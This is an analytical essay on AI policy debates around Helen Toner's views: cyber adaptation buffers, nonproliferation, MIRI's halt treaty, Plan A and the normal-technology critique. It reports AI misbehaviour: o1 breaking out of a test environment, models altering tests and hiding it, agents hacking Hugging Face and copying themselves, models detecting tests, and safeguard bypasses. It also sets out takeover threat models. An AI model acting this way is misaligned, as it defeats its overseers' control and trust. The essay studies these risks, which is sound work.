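| 22 May | 45 | Anthropic reports more than 10,000 serious flaws found |
| 2 June | 56 | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations |
| 27 July | 111 | Deadline Moonshot set for releasing Kimi K3's weights |
| 28 August | 143 | Approximate date planned for releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 |

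By this measure the buffer lasted 111 days, but the figure depends heavily on the test. One success in ten isn't clearly worse than three in ten, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time would succeed at most once in ten tries about 15% of the time. But Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average, against 22 for Mythos Preview. In a separate test on 41 known browser flaws, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so for about 20.

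GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came closer. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that malicious actors now had models as capable as Mythos Preview. Using simple techniques, they also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They published this for Anthropic, which sells a closed competitor, so a second measurement is useful. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months before its release. That would be early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed, so on that index the buffer was still open in late August.

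Defenders used the time to find many flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Partners such as Mozilla could fix their own code, but the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software were overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the 150 new organisations less than two weeks later.

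The backlog remained nearly five months into the programme, when Garrity (2026), who works for a company that sells information about software flaws, examined Anthropic's public records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Of 26,153 findings, the main ledger listed 202 as fixed, although a separate Anthropic dashboard gave 421. Many of the findings were minor, so the raw percentage makes the effort look worse than it was, but both figures are still small.

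A patch can also help attackers. When Mozilla publishes a fix, anyone can study it to find the flaw it repairs, and users remain vulnerable until they get the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could find flaws this way for six recent Firefox releases. With about $1,000 of computing, it built a web page that could steal files and saved passwords from anyone who visited it.

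So the 2026 buffer gave defenders enough time to find many flaws, but not enough to fix most of them. That fits Toner's warning about slow-moving defenders. It also suggests that money for open-source maintainers would have helped more than another few weeks of secrecy.

The 111-day lag between the two release dates also doesn't measure how long attackers were delayed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes this lag from the time a given person needs to find a substitute. A criminal might get by with a weaker model and better tools, while a hospital security team that follows the rules waits the full 111 days.

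It is also hard to know how much harm the buffer prevented. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published in October 2026, Lambert (2026) revisited his claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he had seen little public evidence of disaster. A wave of serious disclosures then made him more nervous, but he largely stood by the claim. He may be right, but the fairly calm September came after five months of defensive work, so it can't show what would have happened in April without that work.

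### Schneier and the futility of control

Because of the same short lag, the security expert Bruce Schneier wants to abandon control altogether. Schneier (2026) argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, a July essay for *Foreign Policy*, that restricted access, export controls, kill switches and a pause in research are all futile. Most of these apply in only one country, and most can't reach a model that someone runs on their own computer. A Czech company, Aisle, had already used a smaller model with better software around it to reproduce Mythos Preview's results at finding flaws.

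Schneier also thinks restrictions hurt defenders. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face couldn't use the best American models to analyse the attack, because OpenAI and Anthropic had limited what those models would do in cybersecurity. It used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Schneier wants the US government to promise not to ban models with advanced cyber abilities. The government had recently imposed something close to a ban. Three days after Anthropic released its Fable model in June, it used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from the model, as Schneier (2026) described in *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves*.

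Z.ai has made a commercial version of this argument. According to Baptista and Chen, the company said that smaller security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few closed providers controlling them.

Toner and Schneier both expect dangerous capabilities to spread and want governments to put their effort into defence. But Schneier treats the shrinking of American companies' lead to a few months as a reason to give up on control, whereas Toner thinks those months are what matters. Her argument is better, at least for software, because a temporary measure may still be worth having. Mozilla used a temporary advantage to make a browser with about 200 million users safer. Schneier also overstates how quickly the advantage disappeared. He wrote that Kimi K3 rivalled its American competitors, but AISI and CAISI found it significantly weaker at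 hacking.

Schneier's own observation about Glasswing supports the same conclusion. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it wouldn't explain. If people can't patch flaws as fast as AI finds them, giving everyone the strongest model at once would add to the backlog of unpatched flaws and let attackers exploit them. But his point about Hugging Face is a good one, and it requires a change to Toner's plan. During a buffer, companies should give defensive access to many more organisations than the 50 Anthropic first chose, and have a quick way to admit a company under attack.

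### The case for nonproliferation

The main target of Toner's post was "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They want to keep AI that could cause mass casualties away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Under their plan, governments would track advanced chips, companies would guard model weights against theft, and technical safeguards would stop models from helping with attacks. A separate part of the paper covers rivalry between states, which Toner leaves aside.

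Engineered pandemics are the best reason to side with supporters of tight central control. A software company can patch millions of computers in a day, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. The first Covid-19 vaccine took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome, and in 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of cutting that to 100 days. Suppose an attacker releases a virus and cases double every five days. After 20 doublings in 100 days, ten infections would become more than ten million before the first dose was ready, even if vaccine developers met the goal. It makes little sense to rely on better responses to an attack that could spread this quickly.

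Toner partly concedes this. She wrote that if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive together, "I don't particularly like our chances". In April 2025, she also thought the buffer period had already begun for AI that can help novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI had just said its models were on the cusp of that ability. Ten months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found efforts to build resilience uneven and largely untested.

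That defence may fail doesn't show that restriction would succeed. If models with this ability will eventually run on ordinary computers, the chip-tracking in "Superintelligence Strategy" can delay the pandemic but can't rule it out. The United States also couldn't run a strict regime by itself, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought together American and Chinese experts, and some of them have written about whether their governments could cooperate against misuse by terrorists and criminals, but this is far from an agreement to stop releasing models.

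In biology, restrictions on physical materials may be more promising. Screening DNA orders is itself a kind of nonproliferation, and it restricts something a would-be attacker can't download. Toner lists it among her defensive measures, so her disagreement with Hendrycks and his co-authors is partly about where to apply restrictions.

But they could reasonably ask for longer delays in biology than in software. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes judging a release partly by how much harm society can absorb at the time, so the same model might be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable later. The length of the delay would then depend on the state of the defences instead of a fixed schedule. One difficulty is that a release reaches every country at once, including those whose hospitals are least prepared.

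### Dynamism and stasis

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the philosopher Nick Bostrom follows the worry about unstoppable attacks to its conclusion. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which might be black, meaning a technology that destroys civilisation by default. He writes that protecting civilisation from the worst kind would require constant surveillance of everyone, perhaps before anyone had invented the technology.

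Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, calls this "probably my least favorite existential risk paper of all time". She also published the essay in her newsletter as "In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI". She says we are probably doomed anyway if truly black balls exist, and that people who fixate on them ignore how bad their solutions would be if none exist. She adds that many dangerous technologies are probably grey, meaning that their risk depends on how society is organised. Her answer is incomplete, because a virus that could kill a tenth of humanity would be grey by her standard and might still justify severe measures.

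Toner takes her essay's central contrast from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel favours *dynamism*, "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition", and opposes *stasis*, a regulated world that values stability and control, where people must justify new ideas to boards and commissions. Toner thinks this contrast explains hostility to AI safety better than the usual charge that its supporters hate technology or avoid risk. Most of the supporters she knows are early adopters who are comfortable with long-shot bets. She thinks their taste for control is what bothers critics.

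She gives several examples besides nonproliferation. Many people in AI safety long assumed it would be best to have only a few leading AI projects, or even one, because they would be easier to coordinate and for governments to oversee. In 2023 some pushed for governments to license the training of frontier models. Toner helped run two workshops that August on how licensing might work, and the conclusion was that it wasn't feasible, at least then.

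Her deeper worry is who would control superhuman AI. A single project that built it safely would have great power over everyone else, and Toner notes that plans for one project to win usually put off the question of what happens afterward. The threats she sees to a dynamic future include AI systems taking over, humans gradually giving up control, and people using AI to seize and keep power. If governments prevent a catastrophe by "massively concentrating power", she writes, "we haven't succeeded". On the 80,000 Hours podcast she applied the same concern to foreign policy, objecting to a plan to send hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates, where the government bans political parties.

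Toner admits she has no full solution. Postrel's rules for a dynamic society include letting people act on their own knowledge, making commitments enforceable, and protecting criticism and competition. Toner thinks transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, and independent auditors would fit those rules. She also values open models, with some delay before companies release the most capable ones.

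That delay also concentrates power, which Toner says little about. For much of 2026 Anthropic decided which organisations could use Mythos Preview to defend themselves. Toner also thinks export controls on chips could realistically limit how many players can train frontier models, which would give each remaining player more power. Her position is still consistent if such advantages are brief and outsiders can check how the companies use them. It would be much harder to defend if a temporary lead became permanent, as it might if AI systems took over most of the research on their successors.

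### Systems that escape by themselves

Toner says adaptation buffers are meant for misuse by people. Her post doesn't cover loss of control, and she is "much less sanguine" that adaptation would help with it, because humanity has long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than humans.

The timing also differs. A terrorist has to wait for a capability to spread, but a frontier model that escapes already has it. Toner recounted in Fortune that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face took thousands of actions there over several days. One of those models was unreleased, so the buffer for its abilities had barely begun, and Hugging Face had no chance to prepare for them.

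Defenders also lose their usual advantage. A company can use this year's best model to guard against hackers who have last year's. If the best model has escaped, the company has to rely on a weaker model or on other copies of the same one, which may share its faults.

Some of the preparation would still help. A network that is harder for criminals to enter is also harder for an AI agent to enter, and a plan for restoring hospital computers works whoever attacked them. Buffers could also apply fairly well to an older open-weight model that slips out of an amateur's control, since defenders would have had months to study similar models. These measures might keep many incidents to a limited loss of control. They would do much less against a lasting loss of control over a system more capable than any the defenders have.

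In Toner's terms, loss of control is mostly a risk from frontier systems, the most advanced AI. A few companies with very large computing clusters hold these systems, so a government could examine them without inspecting people's personal computers. Toner can therefore oppose a permanent clampdown on access to AI and still want governments to look closely at what those companies do with unreleased models.

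## The case for halting the development of more capable AI

Toner wants governments to examine the few companies whose computing clusters are large enough to train frontier models. Advocates of a halt would take advantage of how few such companies there are to stop them from training anything more capable. The best-known statement of their case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied AI risk for two decades. The "it" in the title is superintelligence, which Soares defines as AI that is better than the best human at every mental task. In the podcast interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, he told Mounk that if anyone builds it, the most likely result is "literally everybody on the planet dying".

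### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the point that developers grow AI rather than build it, which Toner uses mainly to question whether AI will stay a tool. A programmer can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to a line of code and correct it, but there is no such line to find when an AI starts threatening a journalist, as Microsoft's Sydney chatbot did in 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares think this also means that developers can't choose what an AI ends up pursuing.

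MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay written independently of the book, uses the chess program Stockfish to explain why an AI would pursue anything. Stockfish has no feelings about its opponent, but it changes its plans whenever something gets in the way of winning. An AI needs the same persistence to finish long projects in an unpredictable world, and companies want to sell AI that can do this.

Soares's own example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. Testers gave it a hacking exercise in which it had to steal secret files from several servers, but they had accidentally left one server off. The model broke out of the test environment, started the missing server and added a command that made it hand over the file. OpenAI had trained o1 mostly on mathematics puzzles. The case is good evidence of persistence but weak evidence that training produces aims nobody chose, because the testers had told o1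 to get the file. Better evidence of unchosen aims comes from programmers, who report that some models, when asked to solve a problem, instead changed the tests that checked the solution. When users told them to stop, the models apologised, did it again and hid the change.

MIRI compares training to natural selection to explain why an AI's aims would be wrong. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and one result was a taste for sugar and fat, which led people to nutritious food until they invented junk food. An AI might likewise learn aims that match its developers' wishes in training but no longer match them once it has more options. MIRI concedes that machine learning is much less random than evolution, so the comparison is better evidence that such a mismatch can happen than of how large it would be.

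MIRI next argues that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would win a conflict with humanity. Even without hating anyone, it would have reasons to take control, because people might switch it off or build a rival, and almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources. As a minimum estimate of its abilities, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary humans, and so do nearly 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that experiments and construction would slow them down, but still expects a contest like one between a modern army and an 11th-century one.

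Finally, engineers usually make a new technology safe by watching it fail and trying again, but nobody can try again after extinction. Earlier tests can't fully replace that experience, because an AI that can't take over is in a different situation from one that can. MIRI compares such tests to checking whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Its leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

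Toner agrees with advocates of a halt that nobody has a reliable method of steering more capable AI. She also shares some of their worry that losing control would kill everyone, pointing out that humanity has no experience with machines more capable than people. But her argument for government action needs only a serious chance of losing control, and she doesn't try to prove that everyone would die.

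### From unsteerable to extinct

MIRI's estimate requires high confidence at every step. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a 41% chance of disaster. To get above 90%, they would have to average more than 97% per step. MIRI replies that nobody needs to predict the details, because many paths lead to the same outcome, just as most lottery tickets lose. That is a reasonable answer to doubts about how an AI would win, since the AI needs only one plan to work. It is a weaker answer to doubts about what training does to an AI's aims, which researchers can still investigate.

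The philosopher Joe Carlsmith challenges the idea that there is only one try. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, he points out that researchers can learn from failures that don't kill everyone. They might, for example, catch an AI attempting to take over and study what went wrong. People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising where the stakes are lower. Yudkowsky's side accepts that early failures teach people something but doubts they will teach enough, because the hardest problems may appear only when an AI is capable of taking over. Nobody has a good way to measure how well lessons from today's models will apply to more capable ones, and models that recognise tests make it harder to find out.

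Many AI companies hope to close that gap by having AI do the safety research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team discuss this plan in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think it might work if companies were much more careful than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble. An AI weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve the problem quickly, while a stronger one may itself be misaligned, which would make it hard to get honest work out of it.

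A third reply draws on the economic theory of comparative advantage, which holds that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone worse. A superintelligence might therefore keep people around as trading partners. MIRI answers that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. This refutes the trade argument, but there are still millions of horses, largely because people are fond of them. An AI with even a slight concern for people might keep them alive too. MIRI thinks most aims an AI could end up with leave no room for humans, but developers aren't choosing at random among all possible aims.

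Unsteerable AI doesn't necessarily lead to extinction, and 90% looks too confident. Scher and colleagues make a better argument for a halt to people who doubt that figure. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and that governments impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries for dangers hundreds of times less likely. Toner gave the Senate Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, though she didn't enter the field because she was certain of doom. If a 10% risk is enough to justify a halt, her disagreement with its supporters must be about whether it would work and what its downsides would be.

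### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Some people inside the companies are just as alarmed. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might "kill us all" before the decade ends. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts.

Coxon gave his reasons in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios interview. He said that models were improving quickly, were becoming harder to monitor, and now routinely recognised when someone was testing them. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". He also thought people in the industry were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pressing on.

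Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which is good evidence that he meant it, though he still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Fortune's headline refers to three years at the lab, but he told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so his account is more useful on the industry's mood than on Anthropic's record. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, backed him on the main point, replying that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

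Coxon's fears are close to those of Yudkowsky and Soares, but his reasons are more like Toner's. Competition and unreliable tests are reasons to let outsiders check what companies are doing, at least as much as they are reasons to stop the companies. They also suggest that one company stopping alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the others would carry on.

### A treaty to stop

Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their treaty would begin with the United States and China, which would then bring in everyone else.

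The treaty would ban any training that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train another model on that scale, although people could keep using existing ones. Training that takes between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) specifies that American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve it on site.

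To enforce this, governments would find the world's AI chips and move any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might have that many. Running at 40% of their rated speed, they would need about five years to reach the legal limit, so the margin is comfortable at first.

The margin wouldn't last if research continued, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds every year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink to a single chip within about two and a half years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to prohibit research into more efficient training and more powerful AI chips, though they admit that banning research is "normally a bad idea".

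Toner uses the same trend to argue that restrictions become less effective over time. She concludes that governments shouldn't rely on them permanently, while MIRI's team concludes that governments must stop the research that weakens them. If governments could stop it, her argument would be much weaker. The team hopes to verify the ban through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers, since it estimated in 2025 that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. But AI systems now do a growing share of this work, and interviewing scientists won't reveal everything an AI does on a hidden machine.

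Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had years of proven success, which might take decades. They accept that there is no political will for this yet. On the book's website, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls the text a starting point for a world whose leaders recognize the danger, and says its authors aren't policy experts.

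### Kokotajlo's slower route

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a shorter delay could be enough. In July 2026 he and his co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario of what they think governments should do. In this scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* also considers a Plan S, for "shut it all down", which is closer to what MIRI wants.

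According to *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, Plan A begins with a temporary worldwide pause on training new models. Training then resumes in data centres where inspectors from several countries can see everything. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that the companies would have to publish all their research and training, so that outside scientists could look for dangerous methods and smaller companies could catch up. Other data centres would only run finished models for customers, whose conversations would stay as private as they are today. Slow connections between the chips would make these centres very inefficient for training.

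The two governments would raise the permitted level of AI ability together and pause in the mid-2030s, when AI was about as capable as the best human experts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says companies would then keep the AIs in guarded data centres and have them work on alignment under constant supervision. Superintelligence would follow only once people were very sure they had solved alignment.

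| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Illegal above 10²⁴ operations | Allowed under supervision, with a limit on ability that rises over time |
| Research toward superintelligence | Prohibited | Published |
| Who solves alignment | Human researchers, perhaps over decades | Human-level AIs, supervised by people, by about 2040 |
| If the deal breaks down | Sanctions, then force as a last resort | Either country can destroy the new data centres |

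Alexander gives several reasons not to wait for decades. Arms-control treaties tend to collapse, and New START, the last one limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Better technology would also let more people train dangerous AI. The authors think governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, but someone could use the rest for a secret project. They estimate that such a project would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat. Publishing the research could shorten that time, because the project's researchers could read it too.

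The deal includes self-destruct switches because computing power would build up during a delay. Kokotajlo estimates that if the deal collapsed after the world had built 100 times as many chips, a race to superintelligence would go about ten times faster. He would rather have both countries able to disable the new data centres than have them fire missiles at each other's. He also suggests that America build its centres in Mongolia and China build its in Canada, so that the other side could easily seize them if the switches failed.

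Kokotajlo isn't confident that any of this will happen. After the Hugging Face hack, he put the chance of Plan A at 18%, up from 15%, and the chance that the United States makes no effort to slow down at 20%, down from 30%. He was also encouraged by "Pacing the Frontier", a letter in which about 1,000 AI company employees asked for governments to have the ability to slow development.

### Who would hold the power

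The strongest objection from Toner's side is her worry about concentrated power. A council would run MIRI's treaty, initially made up of the American and Chinese governments, and each could block any change to the treaty's basic terms. Governments would track researchers and chips, possibly for decades. Anyone who prefers a dynamic society, in Toner's sense, has reason to worry about how governments would use those powers.

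Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. This assumes that those people could make it obey them, and MIRI's main argument is that they couldn't. By MIRI's reasoning, the likely alternative to a treaty is extinction, and dictatorship by an AI company is mostly a worry for people who are more optimistic about alignment. The concern about dictatorship is a good argument for those people, and it should carry some weight with Toner, who already fears that someone could use AI to seize power.

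Plan A deals with her objection more directly. Kokotajlo ranks concentration of power second among the dangers, after loss of control and ahead of a third world war. He wants leading AI companies in several countries, so that no single government can take them all over, and he wants courts and legislatures to be able to see how the companies train their systems. The plan would spread control over AI more widely than MIRI's treaty would, but it depends on Washington and Beijing policing the world's chip supply, which would leave them with a great deal of power.

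Toner's own remarks on slowing down are more limited. She supports delaying the release of frontier models, though this wouldn't delay the training of the next ones, and she allows that society might decide against building the most autonomous systems. She takes no position on a verified international halt in either remark, and the doubts about licensing raised at her 2023 workshops don't settle whether such a halt could work now.

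There is more agreement on what to do first. MIRI proposes that the United States and China begin by tracking chips and research at home and sharing limited information, well before they agree to stop anything. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he regretted leaving serious domestic regulation out of the early years of his scenario, because a country that already had good rules might make a deal more easily. Toner's proposals for transparency, auditors and whistleblower protection would fit either plan.

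But halt advocates don't think governments can start there and wait for clear proof of danger. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a model capable of causing a catastrophe, restricting training is no longer enough. Governments would also have to control who could run it, which would require far more intrusive policing than the treaty does.

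## The case that loss of control is the wrong priority

Advocates of a halt think Toner asks for too little. Other critics think governments should concentrate on something else, and they give three reasons that people often treat as one. The first is that AI may be a normal technology that spreads slowly and can be contained by ordinary safeguards. The second is that talk of catastrophe may draw attention away from people AI is already harming, which suits the companies responsible. The third is that the evidence may be too speculative to justify regulation.

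Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the others. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect that the leaders of AI companies may have self-serving reasons for their warnings, but also think dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists whom Toner quoted on AI as a tool, made this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI will change the world only as fast as people and institutions can absorb it, and that people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word doesn't mean that AI's effects will be small, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan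 and Kapoor, 2025) adds that it doesn't mean predictable either.

On this view, a better model has little effect until companies turn it into products, people adopt them, and organisations change how they work. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because the gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around production lines. AI shows some of the same delay. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

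Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected cases that doctors had already begun to treat. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to be cautious about new tools.

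Narayanan and Kapoor's most relevant point about loss of control is their distinction between capability (what a system can do) and power (its ability to change its surroundings). An AI that knows how to empty a bank's accounts, for example, can't do it without access to them. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining power.

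Engineers in other fields already have ways to restrict access. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. Circuit breakers automatically stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and good design makes the system's actions reversible where possible. The hypothetical retailer whose agent copied itself to a second account could have avoided the incident with least privilege, since an agent that cuts cloud-computing bills does not need to read old files containing passwords.

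Narayanan and Kapoor also answer Toner's point about competition. Companies cut corners on safety in the steamboat, mining and meatpacking industries until regulation made them bear the costs. In self-driving cars, the cautious company, Waymo, became the leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Ostrovsky's TIME article *3 Common Misunderstandings About AI in 2025* (2025) gives figures that fit this account and suggest that a technology can spread slowly even when it is safer than what it replaces. Across 100 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had about a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers, yet only 13% of Americans in one survey felt comfortable riding in a driverless car.

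But Cruise needed a licence that regulators could revoke, whereas an American AI company needs no licence to run an unreleased model in its own data centre. The example therefore supports some form of outside oversight at least as much as it supports relying on the market.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spot dangerous systems early. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory. This argument is less convincing, because some models already behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can detect it by looking inside a model and by using other AI systems. That may work, but the methods are still immature.

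They say what could prove them wrong. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A clear AI lead at either would count against them, as would rapid adoption of AI in work where errors are dangerous. On loss of control, the strongest evidence against them would be a serious incident at a company that already had the known safeguards in place, because an incident at a company without them would mainly show that the safeguards were needed.

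### What changed after the summer of 2026

In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan revisited their argument in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They maintain that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face hack, but concede that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing models. They also concede that they underplayed jaggedness, the unevenness of AI ability, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

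Toner had emphasised that unevenness the previous year. Ostrovsky quotes her suggestion that AI may "keep getting better" but also "keep sucking in important ways". A model that is bad at personal shopping can still be excellent at hacking, so its failures at everyday tasks don't show that it is harmless.

Kapoor and Narayanan have kept much of their position. They think extra money would do more good spent on controlling agents than on aligning them. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, and want governments to defend against specific dangers such as cyberattacks and engineered pandemics. They say the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because the public learned about misbehaving agents while those agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. The hypothesis would be less plausible if a company discovered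 that its agents had been breaking into other systems for a year without anyone noticing.

Their concession about development matters more than they suggest. The 2025 essay argued that AI's risks arise mainly in deployment, so slow adoption would give society time to prepare. But an AI company can start using a model internally on the day it finishes training it, without having to persuade a hospital or a bank to adopt it. Slow adoption is still a good reason to expect gradual change in the wider economy, but it offers little protection against an accident with an unreleased model.

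The revised argument gives less reason to oppose Toner than the 2025 version did. Kapoor and Narayanan now say there is an urgent need for policies to prevent loss-of-control incidents. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies govern themselves. They still disagree with people who expect superintelligence soon, but Toner's case for oversight doesn't depend on that expectation.

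### Distraction and self-interest

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the distraction argument in a 2023 *Scientific American* article, urging readers to focus on real harms such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography instead of "end-of-humanity hype". Legislators have limited time, and time spent on extinction leaves less for people jailed because of a faulty facial-recognition match. The hype can also be good for business, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and a story about a machine "going rogue" shifts blame away from the people who gave it internet access.

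These critics kept making the argument after the incidents of 2026. In *AI Safety Needs More Evidence and Less Fruitcake Speculation*, published in the *American Prospect*, Cooper (2026) jokes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI want the government to help them "set up a cartel". The underlying concern is serious, because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Companies that want to slow down together may therefore need special permission, which could protect the leaders from competitors. Cooper also thinks advocates from the effective altruist and rationalist movements have taken over the policy debate in Washington. That criticism also applies to Toner, whose centre gets most of its money from a funder close to effective altruism.

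Other critics object to how people describe the incidents. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) complains that commentators accepted an industry-led story about powerful agents when OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) criticises a viral post in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as "secret AI civilizations". Marcus quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who called Patel's summary dangerously misleading but thought the incident showed a need to "massively improve" testing and containment.

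The critics are right that companies have an interest in how people see this technology, but motives on either side don't show how dangerous AI is. A seller of burglar alarms has an interest in saying that burglaries are rising, and the way to check is to look at the crime figures. Suspicion about motives can also apply to the other side. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

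The industry also hasn't consistently promoted fear. In their Lawfare article *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, Arnold and Toner (2024) quote an executive at a large technology company who wanted no regulation until there was "meaningful harm that is actually happening". They also describe a venture capitalist's manifesto that listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as enemies, so its author evidently didn't see fear of extinction as a useful distraction from ethics.

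The claim that companies warn of catastrophe for their own benefit would be weaker if they supported laws that let outsiders inspect them and made them pay for damage, without asking for permission to coordinate with rivals. The claim about distraction depends on whether concern about catastrophe reduces concern about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but didn't make them less worried about immediate harms.

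That is good evidence about the public, though legislators and grantmakers may behave differently because they have fixed budgets. In Congress, at least, concern about catastrophe wasn't crowding out other AI legislation when Arnold and Toner wrote. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills, and most had stalled. Arnold and Toner blamed industry lobbying, and thought the feud between the two camps they called "doomers" and "ethicists" was helping the lobbyists.

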